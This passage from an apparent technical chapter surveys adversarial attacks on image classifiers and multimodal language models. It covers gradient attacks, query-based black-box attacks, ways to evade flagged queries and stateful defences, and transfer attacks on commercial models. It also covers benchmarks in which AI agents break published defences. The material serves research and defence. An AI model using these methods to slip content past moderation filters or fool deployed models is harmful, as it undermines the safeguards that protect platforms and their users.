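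With ε = 0.25, the attack made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of a test set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. This ε allows each pixel to change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, but the pixels in the original images are almost all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits.

### Many small steps

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image all the way to the edge of the budget. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) instead computes a new gradient after every small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard test. It works as follows:

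1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction given by the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. Any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest allowed value, and so does any pixel that has left the valid brightness range.
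5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. The attacker can then restart from other random points and keep the most harmful result.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Suppose a pixel has an original brightness of 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The attacker may change it to any value from 92 to 108. If it has reached 107 and the gradient is positive, the next step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. With a budget on Euclidean distance, the projection acts on the whole image. If the perturbation is longer than ε, the attacker shrinks it to length ε and keeps its direction.

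Attacks that take more steps can reduce a classifier's accuracy further. One network that Mądry's team had hardened against attack classified 87.3% of small, unaltered photographs correctly. FGSM, which takes one step, reduced its accuracy to 56.1%. Seven steps of PGD reduced it to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find images with a much higher loss, though they grant that isolated ones may exist.

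### The smallest successful change

FGSM and PGD fix a budget and look for the most harm within it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, as Szegedy's group had done. The problem in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) is to

minimise D(x, x + δ) such that C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where C is the classifier's answer, n is the number of pixel values and D is one of the three usual measures of distance. The condition C(x + δ) = t is awkward, because the answer either is t or is not, which leaves no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a measure of how far the classifier is from answering t:

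minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · F(x + δ)

F(x′) = max(Z_other(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Here Z_t is the network's raw score for t, before a final *softmax* step turns the scores into probabilities, and Z_other is the highest raw score among the other labels. If "panda" scores 12 and the target, "gibbon", scores 5, F is 7, and it falls to zero when the two scores are equal. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by a margin. The constant c sets how much added distance the attack accepts in exchange for a wrong answer, and the attacker tries several values. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) notes that the Euclidean version produces small distortions, while the other two distances are poorly suited to gradient descent.

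Using raw scores mattered for a defence called *defensive distillation*, which trains a network so that the inputs to its softmax are very large. Suppose it multiplies the two scores by 100, to 1,200 and 500. The probability of "gibbon" is then about e⁻⁷⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero at ordinary precision. The gradient of the loss also becomes zero, so it gives FGSM no direction in which to change the image.

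Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the softmax inputs again and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Distillation had disabled the attacks people were using to test it without making the network any harder to fool.

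### Why small changes work

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the oldest of the main explanations, which is based on linearity. Developers build neural networks largely from near-linear parts because these are easier to train, and in a linear sum many tiny changes add up. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM is exactly the strongest attack within the budget. One such classifier told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, but misclassified 99% of the FGSM images at ε = 0.25. The main evidence that the explanation carries over to neural networks is that the same single step fools them too. In a control experiment, networks trained on digits with random changes of the same size still misclassified at least 86% of the FGSM images, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out.

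But if the loss were linear across the whole budget, PGD's extra steps would gain nothing. Mądry and colleagues also found harmful perturbations that go partly against the gradient at the original image. Networks they trained on FGSM images with a large ε learned to handle those images but had no resistance to PGD. Near-linearity seems to explain why harmful changes exist close to an image better than it explains what happens farther out.

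Another explanation is that networks learn patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change to the photograph can reverse. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued this in 2019 and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They picked a random class for each training photograph, altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then relabelled it to match. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the assigned classes.

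Fragile patterns can't be the whole explanation, because Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed perturbations that fool a network but contain nothing another network can learn from. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, by Ang Li and colleagues, tested the idea again in 2023 with networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The fragile patterns lost most of their usefulness in these networks, so they may be shortcuts specific to training on labels more than general facts about what cats look like.

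In a third line of work, researchers study whether robust classifiers are harder to learn. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues analysed an artificial problem in 2018 in which the two classes are overlapping normal distributions in d dimensions. They proved that a single labelled example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn one that resists small changes to its input grows roughly with √d, whatever the learning method. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues constructed a different problem in which a robust classifier exists and the data are enough to identify it, but no algorithm in a broad class can find it in a reasonable time.

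Both theorems concern made-up problems, so we need experiments to learn how far they apply to photographs. Mądry and colleagues found that network size matters. A very small network could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when they trained it against PGD, it gave every digit the same label. More data also helps. The leading defended network for CIFAR-10 trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the 50,000 photographs in the original training set.

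### Adversarial training

The most successful defence so far is to train the network on adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the first practical version, in which half the training loss came from ordinary digits and half from FGSM versions of them, regenerated as the network changed. The error rate on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence on those it misclassified was still 81.4%. With a larger network, the error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to about 0.78%.

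Mądry and colleagues put the idea in a general form. The developer looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed perturbations and E is the average over images. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem and the minimum outside is the developer's. The formula closely resembles the worst-case error defined for the baggage detector, with a loss in place of a count of errors so that training can reduce it.

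In practice the developer attacks each batch of images with PGD, using the current weights, and then updates the weights as if the attacked images were ordinary training data. This update holds δ fixed, even though the most harmful δ changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact, because the update then still moves the weights in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds here, because the networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

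For handwritten digits and ε = 0.3, the resulting network classified 98.8% of ordinary images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 random restarts. Results were worse on CIFAR-10, where the network trained with ε = 8/255 classified 87.3% of ordinary photographs correctly and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% on ordinary photographs with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered accuracy by about eight points. The theory of fragile patterns predicts such a drop, because a network that ignores patterns with real predictive value loses some accuracy. Adversarial training also took about eight times as much computation, since each of the seven attack steps needs its own gradient.

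If the loss is small for every perturbation in S, no attack within S can succeed. But the developer knows the loss only at the perturbations PGD has found, so adversarial training doesn't prove that better attacks will fail.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* does offer a proof, for a smaller budget. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out its exact guarantee in 2019. The developer starts with a classifier f and builds a new one, g, from it. To classify an image, g makes many copies, adds normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often. Suppose f gives label A with probability at least p_A under this noise, and every other label with probability at most p_B. Then g answers A for every image within a Euclidean distance of

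R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The guarantee holds because an attacker who moves the image by a distance r also moves the cloud of noisy copies by r, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. With two labels, the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which reaches one half at r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The formula for R gives the same value when p_B = 1 − p_A. Ford and colleagues' formula for a linear classifier has the same form, so the error rate under noise determines both the distance to a linear classifier's nearest error and the safe distance for a smoothed classifier.

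For example, let σ be 0.5, p_A 0.9 and p_B 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so an attacker could change every one by 0.0115, or about 3/255, without changing the answer. An attacker allowed to change each value by 8/255 could move the image a distance of up to 1.74, well beyond the guarantee. To extend the guarantee to that distance with the same σ, p_A would have to be about 0.9997.

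The developer also has to estimate p_A by sampling. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies receive label A, the developer can only be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which limits R to about 1.23. Using more copies takes more computation for every image. Adding more noise raises σ but also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p_A and the accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Defences that hid the gradient

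Most published defences have come without a proof, and many failed in the same way as distillation. They made the gradient useless to an attacker, but input changes that fool the classifier still existed. Researchers call this *gradient masking*, and say that a defence whose design causes it has *obfuscated gradients*. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three causes, and each has a standard countermeasure.

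| Cause | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| A step has no usable gradient | The defence compresses the image as a JPEG file, which rounds values off | Run the step normally, but compute the gradient through a smooth substitute |
| The defence is random | It adds fresh noise to each input | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| The gradient vanishes or explodes over many repeated steps | It cleans the image by running a network again and again | Restate the problem in variables that avoid the repeated steps |

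*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker who knows the weights, but none came with a proof that it would. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's adaptive attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

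Researchers who proposed defences then began to test them with adaptive attacks of their own. In 2020, however, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, including several that had already been through such tests. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

A developer who tests a defence has a reason to stop once the attack fails, even though it may have failed because it was weak. Sometimes the reported accuracy is high enough to show that the attack was weak. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy on handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.7. Any budget above 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could score that well against a competent attack.

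Other warning signs of gradient masking include a one-step attack that does better than a many-step one, and a random search that finds errors gradient-based attacks missed. Researchers often use a list of five such signs as a test. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can mask its gradients without showing these signs, so passing the test is only weak evidence that the gradients aren't masked.

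Standardised attacks have helped more. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, combines two forms of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a random search that needs no gradient. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein used it to retest more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

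Even so, the cycle has continued. *Diffusion purification* adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Talluri writes that its reported robustness collapsed in 2025, when Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found much the same with simpler defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. JPEG compression gave 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about it, but only 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The samples were small, with 60 pages in the first condition, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

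### What the best defended networks score

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack and also records the results of stronger adaptive attacks. Its rules discourage defences that mainly obstruct gradients, except for methods with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing. The table compares the leaderboard's top networks in April 2026 with the networks from 2017. Every budget in the table limits how much any pixel value can change.

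| Network | Images | ε | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| RobustBench leader, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| RobustBench leader, 2026 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |

CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10's but in a hundred classes, and the best network on RobustBench still gets more than half of them wrong under attack. On CIFAR-10, defended networks still lose some accuracy on ordinary photographs, though less than they used to. The top-ranked network gets about 6% of ordinary photographs wrong, while the best undefended networks get fewer than 1% wrong.

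The second-placed network on CIFAR-10 shows why the leaderboard needs adaptive attacks. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to the leader's design. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.3%, which would have put it first, but an attack that computed the gradient through a substitute for the new operation reduced its accuracy to 73.1%, below the leader's. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with MeanSparse fell from 44.8% to 42.3%, again just below that of the network it was meant to improve.

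The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from a 2024 study by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who measured how accuracy under attack grows with network size and the amount of data. Their curves level off at about 90%, and even approaching that would take an impractical amount of computation. They also showed people some of the attacked photographs and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because a change of 8/255 sometimes makes the object in such a small picture unrecognisable. If they are right, the errors that remain at 90% reflect a flaw in the test, but the gap between the leading network's 74% and 90% is still a weakness of the networks.

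### AI agents that break defences

Breaking a defence used to take an expert who could read its code, find where the gradient went wrong and write an attack that exploited the flaw. AutoAdvExBench measures how well AI agents can do this work. To build it, Carlini and colleagues started with more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them down to 211 that described distinct defences and came with code, and got 46 of these to run. The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, and the team added 24 cleaner ones from a course on evaluating defences.

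The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must produce altered versions within the budget. It succeeds if the defended network's accuracy falls below half its normal value. The team had the agent work through four stages, which correspond closely to the attacks described above. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code in March 2025, got this far with the 51 implementations:

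| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable, so that it has a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a working PGD attack | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. On the course's tidier code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences. The agent also struggled with obfuscated gradients, and when the gradient existed but did not point toward a successful attack, it never found the remedy. Giving it the published paper showing how to break the defence did not help much, so remembered solutions probably explain little of its success. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

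The scores rose within months. In the conference version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, and a group of agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the course's versions. Agents have improved a great deal since, so these figures are better read as a lower bound on what agents can do now.

*Claudini* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though its targets were language models. Agents wrote new attack algorithms, tested them and built on the results without human help, and their algorithms outperformed more than 30 published ones. The agents did much worse without access to the earlier methods, so they were mostly improving on existing ideas. If an agent could do the same against image classifiers, defences could not safely rely on a shortage of expert attackers. Developers could also use the agent to test their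 own defences thoroughly for a few dollars before publishing them.

### The dispute over small perturbations

Almost every score in this section measures robustness to an attacker who can change a given image by at most ε. Gilmer and colleagues found no realistic attacker who is bound by such a limit, since anyone who can edit an image file can usually change it by more than ε. A defence could therefore rise on the leaderboard without stopping any real attacker.

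Defenders of the rule reply that it makes robustness measurable. Mądry and colleagues wanted to state precisely which attacks a network should resist, so that others could check it. They called robustness to well-defined attackers a stepping stone and left better measures of visual similarity for later work. The benchmark for AI agents depends on the automatic grading that such a rule allows.

The rule may also serve as a minimum test. An attacker who can make every change in a set S, and other changes besides, can do at least as much harm as one limited to S. A network that fails at 8/255 will therefore also fail against anyone who has the weights and can edit the image file freely. But a network that passes at 8/255 may still fail at 16/255, or when someone rotates the picture. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack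 at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most harmful kind of attack.

The minimum test also assumes that the attacker can make these small changes, as someone who uploads an image file to a website can. The passenger with the knife can move a shoe or turn the blade on its edge, but cannot raise one pixel of the X-ray image by 8/255 and lower its neighbour by the same amount. A baggage detector's result on the laboratory test may therefore not predict whether it will detect this passenger's knife.

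## Remote image services that only answer queries

An attacker who uploads an image file to a commercial recognition service controls every pixel but does not have the model's weights. The service returns labels, sometimes with confidence scores. The attacker has to work out a harmful change from these answers, or design one on a different model and hope it also works on the service's model. Both kinds of attack are called black-box, though some need millions of answers from the target and others need none.

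### Training a surrogate model

A *surrogate model* is a model that the attacker owns and uses in place of the target. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes gradients on the surrogate, uses them to alter an image, and sends the altered image to the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained the surrogate on the target's own answers. Their attacker sees only labels and has no large set of labelled images. The main target was a neural network for handwritten digits, hosted by MetaMind, a service that trained models on data its customers uploaded. The attack works as follows:

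1. Collect a few images of the right kind. The team used 150 digits from a public test set, and in another experiment 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.
2. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel a small step in the direction that changes the surrogate's score for its label. Add the new images to the set, which doubles its size, and repeat steps 2 to 4.
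5. Attack the surrogate with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, and send the results to the target.

Six rounds of doubling turned the 100 hand-drawn digits into 6,400 images. With ε = 0.3, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits when the surrogate had started from the public test set, and 78.72% when it had started from the hand-drawn ones. The surrogate based on hand-drawn digits classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, so the attack did not require an accurate surrogate. The team also attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regression as the surrogate. After 800 queries, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

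These targets were easier to attack than most commercial services. The team had trained them through its own accounts on a standard set of digits, any wrong label counted as a success, and the targets already mislabeled 5% to 8% of unaltered digits.

An attacker can also use a surrogate to get around masked gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained one target on FGSM images with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. An attacker with the target's weights succeeded on 10.12% of digits, but the same attack designed on a surrogate succeeded on 38.54%, because the undefended surrogate still had useful gradients. When the team trained the target with ε = 0.3, the surrogate-based attack's success rate fell to 1.31%.

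### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the service returns scores, the attacker can estimate the target's own gradient. The obvious way is to raise and lower one pixel value at a time and see how the score changes, which takes two queries per value. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a single gradient would take 536,406 queries.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. Let P(x) be the probability that the service gives to the label the attacker wants, and let each uᵢ be a pattern of random noise. The estimate is

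g ≈ (1/2nσ) Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where n is the number of patterns and σ is a small step, 0.001 in the experiments. If adding a pattern raises the probability, the estimate shifts towards that pattern, and otherwise away from it. A batch of 50 noisy copies gives only a rough direction, but that is enough for PGD, the many-step gradient attack.

Many services return less than this. If a service gives only its top label and that label's score, the label the attacker wants will not appear at first. The attacker can start from a photograph of an object with the wanted label, such as a dog, and gradually change it into the photograph they want misclassified while keeping "dog" as the top answer. If the service gives no scores, the attacker can estimate a score by adding noise to the image many times and counting how often the service still returns the same label.

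The team tested all three versions on an ordinary image classifier with ε = 0.05, choosing the wrong label at random for each image. The last column gives the cost of a median attack at the price of one service from Clarifai, an image-recognition company. At the time, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for that service after the first 2,500.

| What the service returns | Success rate | Median queries per image | Approximate cost |
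|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own data. The service returns scores for a varying number of labels, and Google does not publish the full list. The team altered a photograph of skiers, with ε = 0.1, so that the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. This showed that an attacker can make a large commercial service output a chosen label. But the paper reports only this one image and gives no success rate or number of queries, so readers can't tell how reliably the attack works.

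### Walking along the decision boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found a simpler way to attack a model using only its labels. Their Boundary Attack starts with an image that the target already labels as the attacker wants, even if it looks very different from the original. It then takes a random step that stays at the same distance from the original, followed by a small step towards the original. If the label stays the same, the attacker keeps the new image. Otherwise, the attacker goes back to the previous image and tries another direction.

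The attacker has the wanted label from the beginning and uses queries only to make the change smaller. In one example, about 10,000 queries turned a photograph of a dalmatian into one that people would recognise as a cat but that the model still labelled as a dalmatian. The attack needed about 1.2 million queries per photograph to reach the smallest change it could find, which was about as small as the changes found by attackers who had the model's weights. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, which recognised brands and celebrities. They show five altered images for each model, some with slightly visible noise, but report no success rate.

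The Boundary Attack learns little from a failed step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used failures as well as successes to estimate a gradient. Each round has three parts:

1. Search between the current image and the original for the boundary where the label changes, halving the interval with each query.
2. Send at least 100 slightly altered copies of the image at the boundary. Average the directions of the alterations, reversing those that brought back the correct label. The result approximates the gradient.
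3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the target still gives the wrong label.

HopSkipJump needed 1,000 queries to find adversarial changes within 8/255 for about 70% of small photographs, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000. Attacks are harder on larger photographs and when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. On photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the median Euclidean distance between the original and altered images after 1,000 queries was 9.75 when any wrong label counted, but 72 when the target label was chosen at random. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.84 and 10.95.

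### Queries that raise an alarm

Someone who owns a device that runs the model can query it as often as they like for free. A customer of an online service pays for each query but isn't penalized for sending odd pictures. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture onto a social media site may lose the account after a few failed attempts.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should therefore not count all queries equally. A query is *flagged* if the model recognises it as the forbidden thing. They write the cost of an attack as

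cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged ones, c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of being flagged. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimated that c₀ is between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of c_flagged.

Existing attacks perform poorly by this measure, with at least half of the queries flagged in every attack the team tested. HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries to reach a given distance, of which 953 were flagged. RayS, an attack that limits the largest change to any pixel, needed only 328, but 244 of them were flagged.

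Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more queries overall. Suppose the decision boundary lies among 10,000 positions between the original image, which is flagged, and an image that passes. A binary search finds it in about 14 queries, around half of them flagged. Starting from the image that passes and moving one position at a time may take thousands of queries, but only the last is flagged.

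With this method and a different gradient estimate, HopSkipJump needed about 610 flagged queries instead of 953, but more than 1.1 million ordinary ones instead of about 800. If an ordinary query counts a thousandth as much as a flagged one, the weighted total rises from the equivalent of about 955 flagged queries to 1,745. If it counts a ten-thousandth as much, the total falls to about 725. The better attack therefore depends on a ratio that outsiders can only guess. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, developed attacks that take this ratio as a setting and minimise the weighted total, instead of avoiding flagged queries no matter how many ordinary ones that takes.

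RayS benefited more from trading extra queries for fewer flagged ones. Against a commercial filter for explicit images, the modified version needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172, with only about a fifth more queries overall. If a site restricts an account after seven violations, as Facebook did, the attack would still use up about 12 accounts for one image. No version comes close to working for an attacker who must avoid flagged queries entirely.

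Training a surrogate on the target's labels has the same problem, because the attacker must also send forbidden examples to the target. Training a surrogate on other data requires no queries to the target, so it raises no flags before the attack itself.

### Detecting a sequence of similar queries

A defender can also detect query attacks by their pattern, because they send many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary customers rarely do. *Stateful defences* store a compact fingerprint of each query and reject a new query, or ban the account, if it matches a stored one too closely. One such defence, Blacklight, compares queries across all accounts, so opening new accounts does not help. Its developers estimated that an attacker who waited for its memory to be cleared each day would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

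In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) confirmed that six standard attacks, including HopSkipJump, never succeeded against Blacklight. They then designed adaptive versions, which use the rejections to learn how different queries must be to avoid rejection. HopSkipJump's success rate rose from zero to 82% on small photographs, with an average of 1,615 queries per successful attack, and to 50% on larger ones, with an average of 27,620. For every combination of a dataset and one of the three defences that reject queries, at least one adaptive attack had a success rate of 99% or more. The extra queries would cost between $1 and $18 at online services' prices.

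Defences that hid their gradients also looked perfect until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Still, the adaptive attacks only work if the attacker can keep querying after many rejections. A service that linked accounts to verified people and banned them after a few rejections would make these attacks much harder, though it would also lock out some innocent customers. No defence of this kind can stop a single-query transfer attack, because there is no sequence of queries to detect.

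### Why attacks transfer, and when they fail

The linear detector with 1,000 inputs shows how little two models need to have in common for an attack built on one to work on the other. Changing one input could move the detector's score by 0.005, and the attacker needed to move it by 1. Suppose the attacker chooses the changes using a surrogate whose weights have the same sign as the detector's for only 600 of the inputs. Then 600 changes push the score the right way and 400 push it back, so it moves by 200 × 0.005 = 1, which is just enough. If the signs match for only 550 inputs, the score moves by 0.5 and the attack fails, unless the attacker may change each input by twice as much.

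Real networks can agree this much because they learn from similar images and pick up some of the same patterns. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that attacks transfer even between models trained by different techniques. According to work reviewed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), transfer may fail because the two models' gradients point in different directions, or because the attack exploits a fragile pattern that only the surrogate has learned.

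The choice of surrogate therefore affects how well an attack transfers. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), attacks transferred well between closely related networks, such as a small and a large version of one design, and usually less well between unrelated ones. Adversarially trained surrogates produced attacks that transferred more widely, apparently because these surrogates rely on broader parts of the image that other networks also use. Adversarial training, a published defence, can thus help an attacker who does not know the target's design.

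Transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants a particular label, because the changes to the image must produce that label on both models, not just cause an error on both. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai, designed on several surrogates at once, in which only 18% of the images received the chosen label. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) shows that such attacks can also work on Google Cloud Vision, which labelled images of a hamster and an arctic fox as corn after an attack designed on one public network.

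More recent tests on four Chinese labelling services counted any wrong label as a success. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports that the services labelled 60% of unaltered images correctly on average, and between 23% and 36% after various earlier transfer attacks. The best attack differed between services. One called RAP reduced Alibaba's accuracy from 81.3% to 22.6%, but Huawei's only from 64.3% to 47.2%. An older attack, MI-FGSM, reduced Huawei's accuracy to 25.0%, but Alibaba's only to 44.8%. An attacker who cannot test attacks on a service beforehand therefore cannot be sure which one to use.

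### Transfer to commercial multimodal models

Multimodal models take images along with text and answer in words, so an attacker can aim for a false description instead of a false label. The attacker usually picks a source image and a target image, then slightly alters the source until several public models, trained to match pictures with captions, represent it much like the target. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered image of a panda as a dog. When the source was a waterbird and the target a pair of scissors, however, the descriptions only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features.

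Attack success rates vary widely between models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In one of its comparisons, an attack succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-4o but only 17% on Claude 3.5. Newer models may be somewhat harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) attacked both pictures and captions, then tested whether models could still tell if the two matched. It found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 ones.

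The strongest recent attack result comes from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which used 1,000 pairs of images to attack three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average success rate was 66.7%, 21.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier attack. The models' descriptions had an average similarity of 54% to the target.

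Success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) asked slightly older models to describe 1,000 altered images and counted only descriptions with a similarity of at least 90% as successes. Its best attack succeeded on 3.3% to 15.0% of images, depending on the model, although the average similarity was between 41% and 61%. The 66.7% would probably be much lower under this stricter rule. Claude models were the easiest to fool in this test, so the earlier result for Claude 3.5 does not mean that one company's models are generally safer.

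### One try without rehearsal

In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) come closer to testing the single crafted input. They prepared each altered image in advance, without querying the target, and presented it once. They counted the wrong answers that 13 commercial and open models gave to 832 questions about physical scenes, such as what a car will do next or whether a robot has finished its task.

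| Change to the image | Wrong answers, average of 13 models |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Attack confined to parts of the image | 33.0% |
| Five attacks on the whole image | 43.3% to 54.6% |
| Simple blend of the original and a target image | 44.8% |

The best attack raised the error rate by about 22 percentage points above its ordinary level. Blending two images, which requires no surrogate model, raised it by 12. The comparison is not quite fair to the attacks, because they had to keep each pixel change small and the blend did not. But an attacker whose image nobody else will see has no reason to keep the changes small, and would gain little from most of these methods. The attack confined to parts of the image, which was meant to be more physically plausible, barely raised the error rate. Neither larger models nor models with extra training in physical reasoning were consistently safer.

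Average transfer rates are also less useful to an attacker who has only one try. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Ziv Katzir and Yuval Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will transfer to an unseen model. This may not matter to an attacker who can upload a hundred altered pictures, but it matters to one who can submit only one, because testing the picture on the target would use up that try.

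## Metal objects that hide knives from an X-ray detector

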